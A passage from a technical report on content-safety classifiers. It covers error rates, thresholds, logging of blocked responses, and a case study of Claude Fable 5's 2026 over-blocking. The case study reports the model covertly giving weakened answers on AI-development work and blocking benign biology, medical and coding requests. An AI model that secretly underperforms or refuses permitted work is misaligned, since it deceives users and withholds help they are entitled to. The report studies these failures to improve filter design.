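Those error rates would be hard to justify in a store where prohibited responses are rare. The review stopped answers to about 1% of the harmful-labelled prompts and added refusals for 2.4% of the safe ones. If one prompt in 100,000 were harmful, a miss would have to be roughly 250,000 times as bad as a wrong block for the review to be worthwhile. Ordinary prompts look less alarming than XSTest's, so the real ratio should be lower, though by how much is hard to say.

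Jev reviewed only the answers, not the requests, which may explain some of the mistakes. For example, it blocked an answer to a question about choke holds in judo, where an exchange classifier might have recognised that the question was about a sport. The tiers did let through some harmless answers that the plain request filter had blocked, including one to a question asking what suicide is.

The thresholds affected the results as much as the design did. Raising the plain request filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 reduced its refusals of safe prompts to 4.0%, the same rate as the tiered system with output review. At that threshold, the filter let through 4.6% of harmful-labelled prompts, compared with 5.6% for the tiered system. Retuning all three of the tiered system's thresholds reduced its 5.6% to 3.9%. But Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose these thresholds on the same prompts they used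 for testing, which favours the system with more settings to adjust.

They also ran a fairer check, choosing thresholds on 60% of the prompts and testing them on the rest. They aimed to refuse no more than 10% of safe prompts, but both systems refused 14% of the held-out safe prompts. There were only about 100 of these, so the overshoot could be chance. The best tiered setting used no output review.

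Other limits make it risky to apply the figures to a real store. The language model was small and could write at most 120 tokens, so the study did not test the long, detailed answers that cause the most concern. Software counted a prompt as answered if the reply contained none of 14 refusal phrases. A researcher read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to prompts labelled harmful and found that six were harmless, so the counts overstate how much harmful text got through.

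### How often filters block harmless text

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters on 417 harmless requests, each written to match the topic of a harmful one. They timed the filters separately, on a set of attacks.

| Filter | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 5% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 0.028 |
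| InjecGuard | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 12% | 40.67 |
| OpenAI o3, used as a judge | 14% | 7.22 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 0.219 |

The paper's text gives the times in milliseconds, but its table gives them in seconds, which is far more plausible for a reasoning model such as o3. At $0.0096 per item, running o3 on ten million responses would cost $96,000. PromptGuard, which Meta built to detect attacks on a model, flagged every request, so it would be useless as a general content filter.

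Checking responses usually causes fewer false alarms than checking requests, according to figures in *PGuard* (November 2026). The table below shows the percentage that the detector blocked. The first two columns are averages over XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts that look harmful. Alpaca consists of everyday instructions, and WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot.

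| Detector | Alarming-looking requests | Responses to them | Alpaca responses | WildChat responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 4.86 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 7.48 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 1.94 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 3.97 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 4.16 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 10.29 | 1.63 | 0.46 | 3.94 |
| PGuard, one 9B version | 13.63 | 4.20 | 0.14 | 5.16 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 6.27 | 11.38 | 1.15 | 10.42 |

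Five of the six detectors blocked far fewer responses than requests, which suits a storage check because it screens responses. The exception, PolyGuard, wrongly blocked 22% of the responses to XSTest prompts. *PGuard* treats the WildChat conversations as harmless, but some real users do ask for prohibited material, so the WildChat column may be closer to a flag rate than a false-positive rate. Even the Alpaca figures are high for a large store, since 0.12% of ten million responses is 12,000.

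A detector can also score well on over-blocking by missing a lot of prohibited content. *TRACE* lists WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard among the models that miss much more than they over-block, and ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 among those that do the reverse. It rates YuFeng-XGuard 8B as the most balanced on final responses, yet that model blocked 14.76% of the safe ones and missed 10.60% of the unsafe ones. The same model wrongly blocked less than 1% of responses in *PGuard*'s test. *TRACE* uses many prompts designed to attack a model, and safe responses to those are probably harder to recognise.

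Results can differ even on the same benchmark. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on filtering encrypted text, reports that GradSafe rejected two of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, or 0.2%, while *PGuard* reports 5.9%. The two tests may have used different settings or samples, but an operator who relied on either figure could be wrong by a factor of about 30.

Adding a second detector can raise or lower over-blocking, depending on what it checks. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's tiers, output review could block answers that the request filter had let through, so it could add wrong blocks but not remove any. In a cascade, the second detector can only clear what the first has flagged. When *PGuard* added YuFeng-XGuard as a second stage in a cascade, the share of Alpaca responses blocked fell from 0.215% to 0.056%, or 16 responses. In a separate test on jailbreak prompts, recall stayed the same.

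### Thresholds for each store and each class

The harm from missing prohibited content or blocking acceptable content depends on whether the output is shown to a user or stored. A user whose answer is wrongly blocked on screen can ask again. If a storage check wrongly discards a finished report, asking again may produce a different report, and an agent's work from several hours ago may be impossible to recreate. Quarantining flagged outputs instead of discarding them delays their use but avoids losing them. Missed content is also more harmful in storage than on screen, because the text persists.

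The costs in this table are invented. One unit is the cost of a short delay.

| Store | Cost of a wrong block | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private chat history, blocked responses discarded | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Private chat history, blocked responses quarantined | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Memory shared between agents | 5 | 10,000 | 0.0005 |
| Public share page | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
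| Synthetic training data | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

Quarantine lowers the threshold for chat history twentyfold because the operator can accept more wrong blocks when it can undo them. Wrong blocks do little harm on a share page, where the user keeps the private copy, and even less in synthetic data, where the model can generate another example. The application needs to score each response only once and can compare that score with several thresholds. For example, a response with a 0.0003 probability of containing prohibited content could go into the chat history but not onto a public page.

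Different kinds of content also need different thresholds, partly because their harms differ and partly because a detector's scores mean different things in different categories. *PGuard* has separate thresholds for 29 categories and for requests and responses. One version blocks a response as malicious code at a score of 0.81, while another built on the same language model does so at 0.37. The developers set these values on validation data for each version, so copying a threshold from one detector to another makes no sense.

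Operators can test many thresholds without rerunning the models each time. Cognetti and Krishnamachari saved one answer to each prompt, along with Jev's scores, and calculated the results that every combination of thresholds would have produced. An operator can do the same with labelled responses from each store, then fix the thresholds and test them on responses not used to choose them. Prohibited examples are usually scarce, which makes recall hard to estimate. If a detector catches 18 out of 20 in some category, its true recall could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

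False positives also add up across categories. Ten categories that each wrongly block 0.05% of permitted responses could together block 0.5%, or 50,000 out of ten million. The operator should therefore set a false-positive limit for the whole check and divide it among the categories, giving the largest shares to those where a miss would be worst.

### Whether to block broadly

Blocking broadly is easiest to justify for content that could help someone kill many people. A single miss could do more harm than blocking any number of harmless responses, and nobody can retract a stored response once other systems have copied it. Detectors are also least reliable on new kinds of content, so a low threshold leaves room for error. Anthropic chose this kind of wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5. Broad blocking is easier to defend for storage than for live chat, because a reviewer can release a quarantined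 response the next day and the delay does little harm.

A rule that weighs the harm of missed content against the harm of wrong blocks treats each wrong block as a separate small loss, but in practice the same people suffer many of them. A virologist who loses one note in ten will probably stop trusting the tool and keep notes somewhere without a filter. Similarly, if 98% of the responses in the queue are harmless, reviewers may start approving everything, including the few that are prohibited.

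Blocking more can also make a filter look better without improving it. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates rank models wrongly on biological research prompts. In addition to its 141 main prompts, it has a separate set of 15 that models should refuse. These come from the same source records as its dual-use research prompts, but they ask for usable steps towards harm and have no medical or defensive purpose. A filter that blocked the whole subject would get all 15 right but be useless to researchers.

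The harm from a miss is also easy to overstate for a storage check. If the user has already read the response, blocking the save prevents only the harm that comes from keeping it. That harm may be small for a private history that only one person can open, and treating a miss as 10,000 times worse than a wrongful block would be hard to defend there. The same ratio is easier to defend for weapons instructions that would be saved to a public page or a shared memory, provided the operator quarantines blocked outputs and has enough reviewers to check them all.

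## Over-blocking by the Claude Fable 5 classifiers in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers it had deliberately set to over-block. They screen requests as well as outputs, and they screen outputs before delivery to the user rather than before storage. Many of the blocks therefore stopped a request before the model had written anything, whereas a storage check is always applied to a written response.

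### The launch and the safety margin

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Fable has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier fires, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company's apps switch models automatically and notify the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the API had no automatic fallback by default, so developers who had not set one up received a refusal.

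Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein software, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Building a classifier to separate dangerous work of this kind from ordinary biology would have taken weeks or months longer, so Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries in the meantime.

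Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block a band of requests that are probably benign, which the company calls a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. This amounts to a very low blocking threshold, which is what the cost formula gives when a miss could be catastrophic. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless.

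The operator chooses to block outputs inside the margin, so a more accurate classifier reduces these blocks only if the operator also narrows the margin.

### Fewer than 5% of sessions

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers measured much higher rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from several evaluators. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small independent test that used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark.

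| Tester | What was counted | Share blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general benchmark | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Independent test | 120 academic questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

All five figures can be right. If 4% of sessions concern biology and the classifier blocks every one of them, a biology student cannot use the model for biology, even though 96% of sessions are unaffected. A session rate can also make blocks look more common than they are. If a typical session has 20 requests and blocks fall at random, a 5% session rate means the classifier blocks about 0.26% of requests. But a single block can also affect later answers, because the apps keep the weaker model selected for the rest of the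 conversation unless the user switches back.

The independent test used 15 questions from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, along with 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall block rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects, and with so few questions the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. Still, 15 blocks out of 15 in high-school biology suggest a true rate of at least about 78%.

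Falling back to another model protected users from much of the effect of over-blocking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and at 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. If both scores come from the same answers, Opus correctly answered about 38% of the questions. Developers who had not set up a fallback would have lost those answers.

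### Complaints in the first days

The best-known complaint came from Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported that Fable 5 fell back on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an article in The Register, lists his bug report among several about harmless messages. The greeting itself is very unlikely to have been the cause. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, so something else tied to the account may have triggered them, although Famulare said the context contained no files or tool calls.

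In Understanding AI's article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a reporter asked "What is protein?" and was moved to the weaker model. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. Any over-blocking rate measured in that period therefore applies only to the classifier as it was on the day of the test.

Reece (2026) quotes the developer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who said it was "deeply wrong" that the filters were so sensitive they often blocked even medical questions. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

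The angriest reaction was to Fable 5 giving deliberately weakened answers, without telling users, when it detected work on building advanced language models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling" and the policy researcher Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Within two days, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback.

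Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time to get right (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and so produce very few false positives. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

The share of answers affected by the hidden limits also depends on whose traffic is counted. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have weakened about 30% of their answers. The organisations probably sent more than average, which would lower that share, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

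### The June bypass and its cost to programmers

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. After the relaunch, users complained that the filters were blocking many software development tasks, according to it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*.

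According to Anthropic, the patch prevented little direct harm. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and it classed the behaviour as routine defensive work that fell inside the safety margin. Programmers therefore faced more wrong blocks to close a gap that Anthropic considered minor, although the government's response gave the company a strong reason to close it.

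Anthropic later published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to tell apart: prohibited uses, such as writing malware; high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits; low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find; and benign use, such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block the first two, and they also block "a large fraction" of the third because of the margin. Anthropic expects any blocks in the fourth to be false positives.

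### The August revision

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August over-blocking had become a running joke, and some users had seen sessions stop mid-task. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed content from blocked content. The company described benign uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

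That figure is a relative fall in the number of fallbacks, not a false-positive rate. If the launch version blocked almost every biology query and people kept asking the same kinds of question, the new version would still block roughly 15% of biology queries.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced an updated model in September, describes the 85% differently, as a fall in how often the safeguards are triggered by benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions can imply different results. Suppose the launch classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 800 on elementary questions and 200 on dual-use research. Cutting all fallbacks by 85% would leave 150, so at least 50 of the dual-use requests would now get through. Cutting only the fallbacks on elementary questions by 85% would leave 120 of those and could leave all 200 on dual-use research, for a total fall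 of 68%.

The August announcement gives no matching figure for harmful requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic said only that it had verified the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. A classifier that ignored a random 85% of what it used to flag would also cut fallbacks by 85% but would be useless as a safeguard. The careful rewriting makes that outcome very unlikely, but the published number cannot rule it out.

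The September figures for cybersecurity have a similar problem. Anthropic describes a 60% improvement as fewer false positives in one place and as fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, in another. Part of the change came from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Some blocks that had been correct under the old policy disappeared because the policy changed, not because the classifier became more accurate.

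### What stays blocked, and who can get access

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it kept strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Under the current rules, everyday health questions and biology lessons should get through. A large fraction of queries in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design still fall back to a weaker model, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research.

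| Request to Fable 5.2 | What happens after a block |
|---|---|
| Dual-use biology | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on building advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers |

In the apps, users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If they have turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

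Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those that the biology classifier stops. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. As of September 2026, it also says these categories have its lowest false-positive rates, but gives no figures. Even a low rate could leave many legitimate requests blocked, because false positives are defined by the policy. If the policy says to block virology, a virologist's legitimate question that falls back to Opus 5 does not count as a false positive.

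Organisations that do legitimate life sciences research can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Verified organisations can use the company's most capable models for internal research and development. Their version of Mythos has safeguards designed for professional biology, but its other restrictions stay in place. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government by September and had expanded the programme by November.

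A separate Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access. Anthropic says people who only review code or patch known problems do not need the program, but those who validate exploits or run authorised penetration tests may need it.

### Whether releasing sooner justified the blocks

Anthropic mainly defends the over-blocking by saying that it would otherwise have had to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months. This is a good argument for most users. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 got the same model they would have used without Fable, while people in other fields got a better one. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Fortune before the release that the company knew it would block some benign requests at first and was working to improve the safeguards.

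The argument is weaker for people whose work stopped halfway, and for API developers who received a refusal instead of an answer. It also justifies a temporary margin better than a lasting one. Professional biology was still largely off limits on Fable in November, five months after launch, and a verification programme helps only organisations Anthropic accepts.

Some critics objected to Anthropic making these decisions at all. Behnam Neyshabur, former co-lead of Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while restricting others. Goldman reports both objections in connection with the limits on AI development, and a more accurate classifier would not resolve either.

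### What a storage check can take from the case

An operator should report what share of responses a storage check blocks and what share of sessions lose at least one response. If a check wrongly blocks 0.05% of responses and the errors are independent, an agent that saves 200 notes during a long task has about a 9.5% chance of losing at least one. The operator should also break both rates down by subject, because Anthropic's session rate gave biology users little idea of how often to expect a block.

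Notifying users of a block matters more for storage than for live chat, because a chat user notices a missing answer at once, but a user may not look for a saved answer until weeks later. The notice has to appear where people will read it. Claude Code recorded Fable's fallbacks in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. A visible notice gives attackers some feedback, but the reaction to Fable's hidden limits suggests that users will tolerate a visible block more readily than a hidden one.

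Anthropic lets users report wrong blocks and uses the reports to improve later versions. It also keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. A storage check that quarantines blocked outputs can offer a more useful appeal, because the user can recover the lost work rather than only help prevent the same mistake for others.

The operator should publish two error rates for the same version of the filter: the share of permitted responses it blocks and the share of prohibited responses it misses. In June, Anthropic published a catch rate for one technique but didn't say how many more responses were wrongly blocked. When it reported a fall in blocks in August, it gave no figure for misses. Running labelled samples of permitted and prohibited responses through each new version before release would measure both rates.

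## What to record when a response is blocked

An operator can correct a wrong block only if the application recorded enough about it at the time. Copying the blocked text into a log stores what the filter was meant to keep out, often where more people can read it than could have read the original. But if the log omits the text, a reviewer who sees only "chemical weapons, score 0.62" can't tell whether the filter blocked a recipe or a safety label. Operators can avoid most of both problems by keeping a record of the block without the text in the ordinary log and, where the law allows them to keep the text, storing it in quarantine.

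### A sample block record

Suppose a classifier mistakes the household bleach warning for weapons instructions. The block record might look like this:

```
{
  "time":           "2026-12-01T09:14:07+00:00",
  "request_id":     "req_7f3a91",
  "user":           "u_c41e08d2",
  "category":       "chemical_weapons",
  "detector":       "response-classifier 3.2",
  "policy":         "2026-11",
  "score":          0.62,
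  "threshold":      0.50,
  "outcome":        "QUARANTINE",
  "intended_store": "chat_history",
  "quarantine_id":  "q_58213",
  "text_hash":      "k4:9b07e2..."
}
```

The *Logging Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, says every log entry should record "when, where, who and what". An investigator may need each of these details months later.

| Field | What it lets an investigator do |
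|---|---|
| Time | Match a rise in blocks to a software release or an outage |
| Request identifier | Find the same request in other logs |
| User | See whether a few accounts have most of the blocks, without learning whose they are |
| Category | Compare error rates by subject and choose a reviewer who knows the subject |
| Detector and policy versions | Tell a change in the software from a change in the rules |
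| Score and threshold | See how close the decision was, and count the blocks that a higher threshold would have prevented |
| Outcome | Find out whether anyone can still recover the response |
| Intended store | Judge what the user lost and who could have read the text |
| Quarantine identifier | Request the text itself |
| Text hash | Recognise the same text if it appears again |

The recorded time should be when the block happened, which can be well before the log entry is written. If a backlog delays entries by an hour, a log that gives only the writing time could make blocks that happened before an update appear to have happened after it. OWASP's *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet* recommends a standard date format that includes the offset from UTC, so that entries from servers in different time zones can be compared.

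The request identifier prevents double counting. If the application reroutes a request and the filter blocks three answers in a row, their shared identifier shows that one user lost one answer. If a detector times out, its score should be empty rather than zero.

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows a shorter record from a real product. The record lists the type of content, whether the filter detected it, the filter's confidence and strength setting, and the action taken, but not the text itself. The confidence is a word such as "LOW" rather than a number, so an operator cannot use it to work out how many blocks a slightly different threshold would have prevented.

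A record that links a named person to child abuse material could ruin that person's life if it leaked, even if the block was a mistake. The user field should therefore contain a pseudonym. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises developers to store an identifier with each API call and to hash any user identifiers they send to the company. Somebody must still be able to identify a user who is seriously misusing the system. The European Union's data protection board gives an example from medical research in which researchers receive pseudonymised patient data and a separate trust centre holds the means to match pseudonyms to people (EDPB, 2025). An operator could similarly give the matching key to a privacy team and keep it from the engineers who read the logs.

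Every field in the sample is a code, a number or an identifier, because text copied from a response could contain a line break followed by a fake log entry. OWASP calls this log injection. If a model that reads the policy gives reasons for a block, those reasons belong in quarantine with the response.

OWASP also says that a logging failure should not stop the application from running. If logging fails during a storage check, the application can hold the block record until the log recovers, but it should not save the response in the meantime.

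### Four ways to treat the blocked text

| What the operator keeps | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Counts and alerts | Nobody can tell whether a block was right |
| A keyed hash | Recognising repeats of the same text | Nobody can read the text, and a changed comma gives a different hash |
| A redacted excerpt | A quick judgement of many obvious mistakes | Redaction can remove the detail that decides the case |
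| An encrypted copy in quarantine | A full review and recovery of the response | The operator is holding prohibited content |

Recording only metadata is the safest choice, but it makes wrong blocks hard to correct. Microsoft lets some customers with highly confidential data opt out of human review of their traffic for abuse, but warns that detection may then be less accurate.

A keyed hash of the response adds a little more information. If 400 block records have the same hash, an agent has probably been retrying one response, and a reviewer needs to read it only once. If a user who saw the response on screen appeals and submits their copy, the operator can use the hash to check that it is the text the filter blocked.

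Redacted excerpts work for some content. The bleach label with the name of the gas removed still has the instructions to avoid mixing the product with acids and to move anyone affected to fresh air, so a reviewer would recognise a safety warning. But a synthesis route with the quantities and temperatures removed may look like a textbook summary. Those details are often what make an answer hazardous, so excerpts are least reliable in borderline cases. Excerpts also bring back the risk of log injection, and OWASP's *Implement Security Logging and Monitoring* adds that untrusted text must not run as code in the program that displays the log, which is a real concern if the excerpt comes from malware.

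Keeping an encrypted copy in quarantine is the only option that lets an operator return lost work, so it suits malware and most dual-use science. Encryption may not make it legal to keep CSAM, so the operator should keep only metadata about it unless a reporting law requires more. Encrypting each item with its own key makes later deletion easier, because destroying the key makes every copy of that item unreadable, including those in backups.

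### Why the hash needs a key

```
plain hash:  SHA-256(text)
keyed hash:  HMAC-SHA-256(key, text)
```

Anyone can compute a plain hash and test guesses against it. Suppose an assistant writes "Her phone number is" followed by ten digits, and a filter for personal information blocks the response and logs its hash. A thief who obtains the log and guesses the wording has ten billion possible numbers to try. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds, and the match would reveal the number.

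A thief could not guess a long, newly written answer from its plain hash, but could still use the hash to check whether a document they already have was among the blocked texts.

HMAC, a standard keyed-hashing method, computes the code from the text and a secret key. Without the key, the thief cannot calculate the code for any candidate, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, a law firm's summary, rates such codes as stronger than a simple hash for pseudonyms too. A plain hash of an email address is easy to reverse because lists of email addresses are easy to get.

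This protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret, so the operator should store the key away from the log and use different keys to hash user identifiers and text. After the operator replaces a key, the same text gets a new hash that will not match older records. The "k4" in the sample record identifies the key that produced the hash.

### Who can open the quarantine

If staff could search a quarantine by category, they could easily find weapons instructions in it. Microsoft limits this risk in its abuse monitoring. Its reviewers can see prompts and responses only if the system has flagged them or they are part of a potentially abusive pattern. Reviewers look up individual items by request identifier on specially secured computers, and a team manager has to approve access when it is needed. The block record supports the same arrangement because it gives a reviewer one item's identifier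 and no way to browse the rest.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes similar controls for conversations with its Mythos-class models. By default, no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material. Each access goes into what Anthropic calls a "tamper-proof log" that reviewers cannot suppress or change. OWASP's logging vocabulary has a standard event for reading sensitive data, `sensitive_read`, which records the reader's identity and the file they opened. It has matching events for creating, changing and deleting such data.

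Access limits also protect reviewers, since fewer people see disturbing material. In the earlier example with ten million responses, 56 of every 57 blocked responses were harmless, so boredom would be a bigger problem than distress for most of the queue. Distress is the bigger problem in a queue of accurately detected child abuse material. Reviewers of that queue should be volunteers with short shifts, access to counselling and the right to leave without giving a reason. The software can also reduce what they have to see by showing the category before the text, blurring images until the reviewer chooses to look, and grouping identical items by hash so that nobody reads the same passage twice.

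### Making changes to the log visible

Someone who saved prohibited content on purpose, or opened the quarantine without a good reason, may want to edit the log afterwards. OWASP recommends building in a way to detect altered or deleted records, and OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021) suggests database tables that accept new rows but do not allow changes to old ones. An administrator may be able to remove that restriction, though. Hash chaining makes later changes detectable by including each record's predecessor in its hash:

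```
h_0 = a fixed starting value
h_i = SHA-256(h_(i-1) joined to record_i)
```

If an intruder edits record 4,000 in a log of 10,000, the record no longer matches its stored hash. If the intruder replaces that hash as well, record 4,001 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log.

An intruder who can write to the entire log can recompute all 6,001 hashes in a fraction of a second. The application must therefore regularly copy the latest hash to somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as a separate account or write-once storage. With an hourly copy, the intruder can change at most the last hour's records without creating a mismatch. The copied hash also makes it possible to detect that the log's final records were cut off, since the shortened log would still be a valid chain.

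Chaining cannot reveal a record that the application never wrote. The detector can keep its own count of blocks, and the operator can compare it with the number of records in the log to find out whether any are missing. Routinely deleting old records would also break the chain, unless the application chains a hash of each record and keeps the hashes after the records are deleted.

### Text that leaks through traces and error messages

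Keeping prohibited text out of the block record does little good if another part of the system logs it. Prowler, a cloud-security company, gives an example from Amazon Bedrock in which a guardrail replaces a credit card number in the reply with a label. The same API response includes a trace of what the guardrail did, which contains the original number both in the model's unmasked output and in a field for the matched text. An application that logs the full API response would store the number that the guardrail had removed.

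Some products also log blocked text on purpose. Kong's *Log blocked request and response content* describes an AI gateway setting that writes the original text of a blocked response to the gateway's logs. This may help a developer testing with harmless data, but on live traffic it stores the text that the check is meant to keep out of storage.

AWS suggests that customers turn off Bedrock's invocation logs if they do not want blocked content in them. Doing so may disable alerts that depend on those logs, such as Elastic's ready-made security alert *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*. An operator who wants an alert without storing the text has to build it from block records instead.

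Many tracing tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that programs produce about their own activity. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines standard fields for each call to a language model, including the model's name, the number of tokens, the response identifier and the reason the model stopped. Tools should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, but developers can opt in. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content externally and recording a reference to it, similar to a quarantine identifier. It has not yet specified a common format for those references.

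These defaults leave several gaps:

- An upload hook, which is code that sends content to external storage, is meant to work independently of the settings that control capture. Turning capture off may not stop it.
- Tools built to an older version may behave differently. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed them to capture prompts and responses as long as developers could turn this off.
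- Some tools use their own field names. According to *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post on the web company Vercel's forum, its AI toolkit puts the response in `ai.response.text`, while the standard name is `gen_ai.output.messages`. A rule that deletes only the standard field would miss it.

Error messages are harder to control because developers often add detail to them while fixing a fault. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute warns that sensitive information can leak when a program's logging level is wrong. A developer who switches on debug logging during an outage and forgets to switch it off could store every blocked response for weeks.

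The operator can check for all these leaks with one test. A developer makes up a unique, harmless phrase, sets a test filter to block it and has the model write it. The developer then searches the logs, traces, error reports and backups for the phrase, which should appear only in quarantine.

### Estimating what the filter missed

A prohibited response that passes the filter produces no block record, so even a perfect log of blocks contains no information about misses. To find them, somebody has to read responses that the filter allowed.

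Reading a random sample is impractical when the filter rarely misses prohibited responses. Suppose it allowed ten million responses, ten of them prohibited. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 10,000 × 10 / 10,000,000 = 0.01 prohibited responses on average, so reviewers would have about a 99% chance of finding none. Finding none would let them conclude with 95% confidence only that the filter missed fewer than about 3,000. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten, they would have to read about 2.6 million responses, which would take 86,000 hours at two minutes each.

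Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on responses that scored just below the threshold. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.5 and the reviewers again read 10,000 responses.

| Score | Allowed responses | Prohibited among them | Responses read | Misses found on average | Weight of each miss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 10,000 | 6 | 5,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 30 |
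| Below 0.1 | 9,900,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.0002 | 4,950 |

The reviewers now find about three misses on average instead of 0.01. They cannot simply scale up from the whole sample, because three misses in 10,000 would suggest 3,000 in ten million. Instead, they have to weight each miss by the number of responses it represents:

```
estimated misses = sum over bands of
                   (allowed in band / read in band) × misses found in band
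```

Three misses in the top band, each with a weight of 2, give an estimate of six. The true number is ten, but reviewers usually find none of the four misses in the lower bands. The estimate averages ten over many repetitions because a reviewer very occasionally finds the miss in the bottom band, which adds 4,950 to the estimate.

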